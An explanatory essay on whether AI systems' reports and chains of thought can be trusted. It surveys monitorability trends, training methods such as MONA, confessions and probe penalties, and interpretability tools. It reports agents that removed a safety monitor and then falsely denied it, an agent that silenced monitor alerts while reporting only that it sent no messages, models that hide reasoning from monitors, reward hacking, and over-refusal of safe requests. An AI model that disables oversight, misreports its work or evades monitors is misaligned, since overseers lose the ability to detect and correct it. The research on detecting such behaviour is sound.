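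Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When its reasoning was long, most of the gap disappeared, though it remained in two sets of tests, one of them the health questions that included a patient's opinion. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol's reasoning more plainly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this necessarily shows deliberate concealment, and a short chain of thought may just mean that the task was easy for the model, but either way the overseer has less to read.

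OpenAI also measured whether a model can shape its reasoning on request, such as by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. The company had found models' poor control in earlier tests reassuring, since a model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either. In chains of thought of about 1,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, and still gave the right answer.

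A model's ability to control its reasoning is only a warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between this ability and being hard to monitor varied with the kind of control and the kind of test. Davies and Bearman add that a model would also have to use the ability against its overseers, and might not. Newer models are better at evading monitors when testers instruct them to. However, in OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions still caught almost every attempt.

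OpenAI released Astra because the model appeared to behave better, even though it was harder to monitor. In a simulation of 54,218 of the company's own past coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified these cases by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's provided less evidence than Sol's. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Astra's reasoning also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol.

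Tests that look at outcomes avoid the first problem. In simulated workplaces, unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data fell from 18.8 per cent with Sol to 3.4 per cent with Astra, before OpenAI added instructions about when to ask for approval. This is good evidence that Astra causes fewer visible accidents. But these tests can miss deliberate harm that looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does poorly at safety research, whose actions alone would not distinguish it from a model that was bad at the work. The flu agent's delayed report is similarly ambiguous, because a clerk might also forget to publish something.

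Other developers report milder changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's judgment that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. Google DeepMind also found Argon no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after accounting for length. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, and found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly better at controlling its reasoning than an earlier version. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in more capable models. The trend therefore varies across companies and across the five conditions.

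AISI tests models from several developers. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers explicitly tell them to, though 凤凰网 notes that they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. In separate work, every model AISI tested for cheating attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and often did not reason about it in their chains of thought. This is more worrying for disclosure, because nobody had told the models to conceal the cheating.

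Researchers do not fully know why written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reward training, and that this was associated with its greater ability to do tasks without writing anything, but the company is still investigating the causes. The press has reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which would let it do more reasoning between words, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The company is quite confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

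In September OpenAI promised not to accept a loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of good behaviour but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent with that habit might tell the health officer that the care-home visits were on schedule without mentioning that two homes had refused entry.

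### The monitor that Astra removed

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which an agent's report contradicted its own reasoning during ordinary engineering work at OpenAI. A user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from an existing example, without changing the user's other tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the software that monitors AI systems for misbehaviour. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate" to the example. Both agents treated that phrase as permission to drop the monitor. The new version had no monitor, and an automatic test that had guaranteed monitoring now required that there be none.

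Astra reported that the work was done and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed one, Astra replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. A column in Mint recounts that Astra had acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the monitoring was gone. If that account is right, the chain of thought was more truthful than the report, and anyone who compared the two would have found the lie. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and the incident did not receive the priority level that immediately alerts OpenAI's security team.

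Three days earlier, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had misled a researcher without saying anything false. The researcher had told it not to post messages in the workplace chat while it gathered material there. The agent took this as a reason to suppress the safety monitor's alerts, so the monitor kept recording problems but nobody was notified. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. A city that checked its agent's disclosures only for false statements would accept a report like this.

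The user could have disproved Astra's denial by reading the code, because it concerned an action. The agents' own account doesn't settle why they weakened the monitoring. Both considered whether to keep the safeguard and concluded that routine instructions allowed them to weaken it. That may be a sincere misreading, or a justification for something they already tended to do. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no satisfying explanation. It plans to examine the models' internal activity, rerun the agents many times from the same point, and build pairs of tests. One pair might give an agent the same vague instruction about a monitor and about an ordinary component. If the agent dropped both equally often, the cause would be how it reads instructions, but if it dropped mainly the monitor, it would be using the vague instruction as an excuse.

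## How training makes disclosure more or less honest

Rewarding true reports and penalising the rest may not stop an agent from filing false ones, because a scorer can reward only reports that look true. If the city scored the flu agent's forms by whether the health officer approved them, a misleading form about a bad plan could score as well as an honest form about a good one, and training would strengthen both.

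Penalising bad reasoning can backfire in a similar way. Suppose that withholding the clinic's report earns 10 points in training, because fewer people die, and publishing it earns 8. A monitor reads the agent's chain of thought and deducts 5 points when it finds a plan to withhold the report. If the agent writes the plan out plainly, the monitor finds it nine times in ten, and withholding earns 5.5 points on average. If the agent leaves the plan out of its chain of thought, the monitor catches it one time in ten, and withholding earns 9.5 on average. The penalty has made silent withholding the highest-scoring choice. A deduction of more than 20 points would make publishing score highest, but no deduction would be large enough if the monitor never caught silent withholding.

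*Monitorability is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) says that training directly against a monitor of the chain of thought can teach a model to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to read. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this can happen in practice. It need not happen every time. Training builds on what a model already does, so an agent that never silently withheld news might start publishing it.

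Reasoning can also become less open when nobody scores it. The same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits it learns in one can carry over to the other. Anwar and colleagues cite a study in which a model supervised only on its outputs learned to obscure its reasoning, even on new tasks. In another study, a model trained on invented documents about a monitor and a threat of shutdown began to hide its strategy, without any reward training on its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as another cause.

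### Keeping the reasoning out of the score

Developers have mostly responded by trying to keep chains of thought out of the reward calculation, but they have not always succeeded. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. According to the trading platform Webull, Anthropic put the share at 2.7 per cent or more of training episodes for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and is aiming for less than 0.1 per cent.

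OpenAI made a similar mistake. In some of the training for its recent models, the AI graders could read the models' reasoning. The company found no clear damage to monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, though subtle damage would be hard to measure. To make such measurements easier to repeat, OpenAI published most of its monitorability test data in April 2026 (Guan, Wang et al., 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

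The city cannot protect its form in the same way, because the health officer has to read it and make a decision. The city could keep her decisions out of training, but then the agent would not learn to write better forms. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a system without teaching it to please or evade whoever is checking.

### Approval instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, changes which events can earn a step its reward. Ordinary reward training credits each step with everything that follows it:

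score for step i = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. MONA (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) uses only

score for step i = rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. Under ordinary training, the flu agent's decision on 9 December to hold back the clinic's report would gain credit from every death avoided by February. Under MONA, the officer's judgement on 9 December settles the matter. Training then gives the agent no reason to prepare a plan that pays off only because she did not understand it.

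In one experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70 per cent of the time.

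With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but the monitor found almost nothing. The model was conveying nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who spent $61,113 of her $61,468 income, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

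The experiment is weaker evidence that monitors teach models to hide things. The researchers once accidentally ran it with the monitor's score reversed, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. Ordinary training added a reason to get the information through to the second step.

In a coding experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score, but its programs did better on proper tests it had not seen. In this case, avoiding trivial tests made the model more useful as well as safer.

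Approval has to come from judging the plan. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result that a frozen copy of the model reached from each rewritten application, the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality drove the decisions again. The city can still check the agent's forecasts against what happened, but using February's deaths to score December's steps would bring back ordinary training. A panel of expert forecasters could also bring it back by accident if they predicted that a step would score well without mentioning that it works through a trick.

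MONA doesn't stop an agent from winning approval by deceit in a single step, and writing a disclosure is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent could explain its action before the overseer scores it, but that this may make such deceit more likely. MONA would therefore remove the flu agent's reason to mislead the officer for a gain in February, but not its reason to write a form that pleases her today. An agent might also continue multi-step schemes out of habits learned elsewhere.

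MONA makes systems less capable when overseers fail to recognise good ideas. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves she understood would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because people could still detect most reward hacking and the stakes were low. In the Hugging Face break-in eighteen months later, agents took a long series of steps to trick a scorer. MONA is meant to discourage this kind of behaviour, but nobody has tried it on agents like those.

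### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that scores a model's report on its work separately from the work itself. After the model answers, a further instruction asks it for a confession, which lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the score for the answer.

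In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't easily count words, so it prints "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length, which might fool a hurried grader. In its confession, the model writes that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words and that it did not follow the instruction.

In theory, the model gains nothing by lying in the confession. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), compare the confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect the reward for doing so, and keep whatever it earned by cheating.

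OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is about 9 per cent of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, but 22 per cent if it did so in a fifth. OpenAI says confusion caused almost all of these failures, for example because an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

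A better reason to think the method produces honesty comes from an experiment in which OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers scored higher with the weak judge but lower with a stronger evaluator, so the model was learning to fool the weak judge. False confessions could have fooled the same judge, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one.

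Whether that explanation holds depends on what the model is confessing to. A judge can check a confession about the length of a chef's letter by counting the words. If the flu agent wrote "I delayed the report so that the clinic could check it", a judge would need to know the agent's real reason for the delay. "Nothing to report" is even easier to write, but checking it takes as much work as checking the whole plan. A model that could predict which false statements its judge would accept might find them as easy to write as true ones. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and has not yet shown that the honesty survives much heavier training.

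Since the confession does not change the score for the answer, the method should barely reduce the system's capability, though the system has to write extra text. For the same reason, the method does nothing to discourage the bad behaviour. A plan is also an answer, so the health officer could ask for a confession about the December plan before approving it. The system might list "residents should hear about vaccine reactions promptly" as an implicit instruction and admit that the plan breaks it.

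She would then reject the plan, which is the purpose of asking. But if her rejections were used in the agent's next round of training, confessions would lower the score for its plans, removing the separation that made confessing safe. The city would have to act on what the agent admits without letting the admission lower its score in training. Some hospitals treat staff reports of their own mistakes similarly.

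### Reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues train the chain of thought itself, which sounds like the mistake that developers have been trying to avoid. The difference is that no monitor takes part, so the model gets no hints about what a monitor would catch. The method rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For one prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, each with its own output. The reasoning z that led to output o earns

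reward = (1/|o|) × [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, z′) over all n chains of thought z′)]

P is the probability that the model would produce the output after reading a chain of thought, and |o| is the length of the output. Suppose the agent writes four chains of thought about the clinic's report, and the first leads it to withhold the report. If the agent would withhold with probability 0.8 after the first chain and 0.4 after each of the others, the average is 0.5. The first chain then scores log(0.8/0.5), about 0.47, before dividing by length. If all four had contained only a statement that the matter needed careful thought, each would fit publishing and withholding equally well and score zero.

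A model could raise this score with a private code, such as beginning with "Firstly" whenever it was about to withhold something. The method therefore penalises changes in what the model does after a given piece of reasoning. Before this training, "Firstly" led to many kinds of output, so giving it a secret meaning would incur a large penalty. The training also concentrates on the least informative three quarters of the reasoning texts, so that the model cannot raise its average score by improving texts that were already clear.

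Anwar and colleagues tried the method on models whose reasoning had become uninformative. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor. Another, a customer-service model, denied product defects.

| Model | Misbehaviour before | After | Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model that evades its monitor | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
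| Customer-service model that denies defects | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating in the coding model. Without the penalty against private codes, it caught 54.5 per cent, but it also flagged a fifth of the honest programs, and far fewer programs worked.

A model's reasoning can become more informative in two ways. The model can behave as before but reveal what it is doing, or it can reason differently and so behave differently. In the coding model, the second was the main cause. The model produced more of the reasoning that had always led it to correct code, so it cheated less. This is good for the user, but it depended on the damaged model still having honest habits.

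The larger limit for disclosure is that reasoning can predict an output perfectly and still give a false reason for it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which introduced this kind of reward, acknowledges that the reward is not guaranteed to help with any particular property an overseer cares about. The reasoning might become more informative about the wording of a notice without revealing whom the notice was meant to please. Every recovery experiment also used a model that researchers had deliberately damaged, so it is unknown whether the method would repair the losses developers see in their strongest systems.

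The method makes reasoning longer, and so slower and more expensive. On a set of ethical questions, one undamaged model's reasoning grew from about 33 sentences to 61. In a third repair, of a model trained to reason briefly, Anwar and colleagues recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80 per cent of the savings in length. Task scores held steady or improved after the repair. The original loss of monitorability was small, about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) similarly found that training for brevity mostly made reasoning less faithful but largely left it monitorable, with more damage where it shortened the reasoning more.

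### Training on signals inside the model

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a training penalty based on a model's internal activity instead of its text. A *probe*, a small detector, reads that activity and scores how strongly some concept is present, and this score is subtracted from the reward.

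Researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A second file contained the exact number, but the instructions told the model not to open it. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates. When training included a penalty from a probe, the model almost never opened the file and solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles without it. Discarding the attempts in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

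The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could succeed without the file by noticing this unstated pattern. "Solving honestly" therefore means only that it didn't open the file. The better evidence is that the effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, on which the researchers had not trained the models. The model that had learned to peek at numbers opened the answer file in 99 per cent of chess puzzles. The penalised models opened it in 0.4 per cent or fewer, and solved more puzzles without peeking than the original model had.

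Another version of the method penalises a model for *relying* on a concept. The model may still represent the concept, as long as changing that representation does not change the output. This is closer to the officer's doubt about whether the agent chose notices because she dislikes closures. Fel and colleagues used this version to stop a model from becoming sycophantic, which here meant giving up its answers when a user objected. Fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples looked sycophantic, so filtering them out hardly helped. When they penalised reliance on an internal direction for sycophancy, the model stayed about as firm as it had been before this stage of training and still gained the intended abilities.

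A developer could try the same with "what this officer wants to hear", but would first need examples that differ in that respect and little else. Giving way on a multiple-choice question is also much simpler than slanting a forecast. None of Goodfire's experiments asked a model to report on itself, so they show changes in behaviour but don't test whether a disclosure would be honest.

Training against a detector can make it unreliable, just as training against a reader of the chain of thought can. The effect depends on how the penalty reaches the model. If it affects only which actions the model favours, the probe mostly keeps working. If training can also adjust the internal activity that the probe reads, the model can lower the probe's score without changing what it does. In the number puzzles, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98 to 57 per cent in that second case (guessing would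 give 50) and stayed between 87 and 90 per cent in the others. A newly fitted probe recovered 97 to 98 per cent accuracy in every case, so the information was still present, but the original probe could no longer read it reliably.

Repeatedly refitting the probe during training is riskier. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed an unwanted concept wherever a simple detector could find it. When they did this often, the network began to encode the concept in combinations of other features. Simple detectors then found almost nothing, but a more complex one could still read the concept almost perfectly. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this line of research but also raises concerns about regularly retrained probes. It argues that training takes the easiest route, so a penalty can work without being unbreakable if behaving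 well is easier than evading it.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) notes that such penalties have led to honesty in some cases and evasion in others. It adds that many studies run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whereas a developer training a large system would more realistically probe the model being trained. Fel and colleagues' results suggest that using the frozen copy is safer for the detector. When they used one to discourage harmful answers, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model also refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests. With much longer training, its answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned excellent scores.

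Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to use. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the method could be a breakthrough, but that its usefulness will depend on whether the gains justify the human work of finding and interpreting each pattern. For the flu agent, someone would have to find the pattern for withholding news before the winter when it mattered.

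## Checking a disclosure against the system's internal workings

The flu agent could put false statements on its form that nobody would ever catch. Its plan moves 1,500 check-ups to January. Suppose the agent has the patients' records, and its calculations imply that the delay will let two cancers grow past the point where surgeons can cure them, killing two people a few years from now. Several hundred people in the city die of cancer every year, so nobody will notice two more deaths or be able to tell which two the delay caused. If the form lists the postponement and adds "no lasting harm", no later record will contradict it.

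*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures show happy people whatever is really going on. The model has to take the tampering into account to predict those pictures, so it contains information about the tampering that people could not get by looking at them. Researchers call this information *latent knowledge*, meaning only that the system's internal activity contains it and that the system's predictions depend on it. Eliciting it means getting the system to report it honestly.

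### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, an added part that answers questions about what the system has worked out, and to score it on questions whose answers people can check. Suppose the city uses 1,000 such questions, such as how many doses a care home received or whether the notices went up on Friday. A *direct translator*, which puts the agent's internal activity into plain words, would get them all right. So would a *human simulator*, which works out what a well-informed health officer would believe and gives that as its answer, because the officer would know these facts. The training score therefore gives no reason to prefer the translator. But the two can disagree on questions the officer would get wrong. Asked whether the postponed check-ups will cause any deaths, the translator would answer "about two" and the simulator would answer "no".

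Mistakes in the answer key make the problem worse. Suppose some clinics logged doses they had in fact thrown away, so officials have the wrong answer to 10 of the 1,000 questions. The simulator gives the officials' answer every time and scores 1,000, while the translator scores 990, so training now favours the simulator.

Simulating a person takes a lot of calculation, but for the flu agent this is only a weak reason to expect training to produce a reporter that translates instead. The agent writes notices to persuade residents and forms that need the officer's approval, so it already has to predict what these people will believe, and a reporter could reuse those predictions with little extra calculation.

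According to Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a notice for one of Christiano's talks, Christiano argues that a solution would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to explain it to a person. A consequence like two extra deaths from cancer would seem to be such a case.

### Probes

Researchers can examine the internal activity directly instead of training a reporter. A language model processes text in a series of stages, called layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. The developer has access to all of these numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

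The simplest tool for reading a model's activations is a probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls "the dumbest possible technique". To build one that detects falsehood, researchers run statements already labelled true or false through the model and record the activations. They then fit a simple classifier to the activations, usually a weighted sum.

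Suppose an activation has only three numbers, although a real one has thousands. The numbers average 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 over the true statements, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 over the false ones. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the weights 0.6, 0 and −0.2. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 0.40 for a typical true statement and 0 for a typical false one, so the researchers set the threshold halfway, at 0.20. In December the agent writes "no lasting harm", and its activation at that moment is 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The score is 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the probe flags the statement. Calculating a score takes very little computation compared with running the model, so a developer can score every word an agent writes.

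*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes an early test on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Probes on the models' middle layers usually recovered the right answer even when the written answer was wrong.

The researchers knew the right answer to every question, but nobody knows the right answers for the check-ups, so there the probe has the same problem as the reporter. If all its labelled examples are statements the officer can check, "true" and "the officer would believe this" fit the labels equally well. A weighted sum is too simple to work out what the officer would believe, so the probe can pick this up only if the agent already represents it. An agent that needs her approval probably does. The city could add old cases in which officials believed something and later found out it was false. Truth and belief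 differ in those cases, but no label can show whether the probe would also tell them apart for facts that nobody ever discovers.

Probes can also wear out if a developer trains the model against them, as happened in Goodfire's number puzzles.

### Turning activity into words

Even a good probe would show the officer only that something is wrong with the sentence about lasting harm. It wouldn't identify cancer. Newer tools translate the system's internal activity into words.

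The J-lens reads out concepts a model represents partway through its processing, such as an intermediate result that never appears in its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that reveals these intermediate steps more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as informal, like something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting.

Other researchers train a model to answer questions about a second model's activations, such as whether the second model is treating its situation as a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewordings of a question moved these models' scores by as much as 10 per cent. The models can also guess from the question, and their answers could be confidently wrong. One model, asked about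 a request to get past an electronic lock, invented a rationale about how memorable a brand name was.

Their own method, developed at Anthropic, needs no question. They make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the describer, receives an activation and writes a short passage about it. The other, the rebuilder, receives only the passage and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both copies to make this quantity small:

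average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original list of numbers, V(h) is the describer's passage and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt list. The bars and the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists at each position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. They report that the copies scored 0.3 to 0.4 before this training, when they had practised only on summaries that another Claude model wrote, and 0.6 to 0.8 afterwards.

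The describer scores well only if its passage gives the rebuilder enough to work with, so the formula doesn't directly reward the passage for being true or readable. It also doesn't reward pleasing anybody, which makes it attractive for checking a disclosure, since the officer's approval may have shaped the form.

### Planted motives and unspoken suspicions

The closest case to a false disclosure came from a training task for Claude Mythos Preview. The task's instructions forbade macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one and added a line at the top of its script saying it hadn't. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the passages describing its internal activity referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader.

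In a simpler case, the researchers tested such a reading by experiment. When a user asked for an odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave one. When the instructions above the request contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the formula, but the passages did mention the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the passages, used the rebuilder to turn the edit into a change in activity, and applied that change to the model at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than a plausible passage, because it shows that what the passage described was affecting the answer. However, small details of the prompt changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public service.

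Anthropic has also used the method to look for models that treat a scenario as a test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding, though the model never mentioned it, on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. A city that tested its agent's honesty on invented plans would want to know about such suspicions, because the agent might fill in the form honestly only when it suspects a trial.

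These percentages are better for comparing settings than for measuring how often a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers took 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if the passage for any one point mentioned a test. If each passage had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false mention, that rule would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The method can also miss real cases. In a blackmail scenario, it found fewer signs of suspicion than the model's own text contained, apparently because the 50 points rarely fell on the relevant lines.

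In the hardest test, an AI auditor had to find a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents listing 52 biases supposedly shared by the models that score AI answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had passages about the model's activity but no access to its training data. With other tools, it succeeded in under 3 per cent.

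Ten independent attempts, each with a 12 per cent chance of success, would find the motive at least once about 72 per cent of the time. But a city that ran ten audits would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and no planted answer to check them against. The passages also worked only at the right depth in the model. When the researchers used a later layer, the passages mentioned particular biases but never the scoring models behind them. And when the auditor could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, a plain search found the motive almost immediately and the passages added nothing.

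### Whether the passages are true

The passages often get details wrong. One passage about a model writing a couplet on a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims repeated in the passages for neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could work out these rules because they had the text the model was processing. They have nothing similar for checking claims about what the model was trying to do, so they judge those claims by rules learned from claims they could check, as the city did with its reporter.

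The describer is also a language model, so it can guess. Given activity about a form, an official and a deadline, it might add that the agent wants approval because that is common in stories about officials. A probe is much less able to invent details. The describer was first trained on summaries in which another Claude model had imagined what a language model would attend to, and nobody has carefully studied what biases these left. The describer and rebuilder could also, in principle, develop a private code, but the researchers found little sign of one, since rewording the passages, shuffling them or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction.

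An accurate passage can still mislead a hasty reader. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The passage at that point in its answer referred to deception, though earlier passages did not. The researchers concluded that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and registered the mismatch as it answered, with no plan to deceive. A separate method of tracing the calculation supported the conclusion that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An overseer who saw only the passage that referred to deception might have shut the model down for lying.

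### How much of a network anyone can read

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers first looked for individual neurons, the simple units that make up a network, that each stood for one concept. When that failed, they looked for concepts in combinations of neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten, this worked well on tiny networks, but by 2025 different teams were finding different combinations in the same model, and a combination that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the combinations generally did no better than simpler methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems.

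Researchers have since returned to individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's calculations can be described as compactly with neurons as with the learned combinations. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons had been interpretable all along. One neuron in an image-recognition network was famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata concluded that it detected pointed shapes, since it also responded to pool tables. Counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main function. Another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

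In 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, that figure is not directly comparable with the later 90 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate for GPT-2 XL of about 70 per cent, from a random sample of 500 neurons, which is still a big change if the standard for "one main job" stayed the same. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's standard is too loose and that several of his examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper is still to come.

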